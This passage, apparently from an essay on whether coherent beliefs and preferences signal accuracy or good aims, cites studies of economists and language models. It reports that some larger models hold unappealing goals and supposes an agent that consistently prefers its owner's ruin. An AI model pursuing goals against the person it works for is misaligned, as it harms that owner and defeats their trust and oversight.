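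Coherence isn't always a sign of accuracy either. In a study of 125 academics, almost all of them economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with the accuracy of those beliefs. The most consistent economist was the least accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found a strong correlation when they compared language models on stock forecasts, so the connection may depend on the task and on how widely the forecasters differ in ability.

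Passing the test also doesn't show that an agent's aims are good. Andrews reports that the larger models in *Utility Engineering* largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. An agent that consistently prefers its owner's ruin would refuse to go round the dean's loop, because the fees would leave it less money to bring about that ruin.
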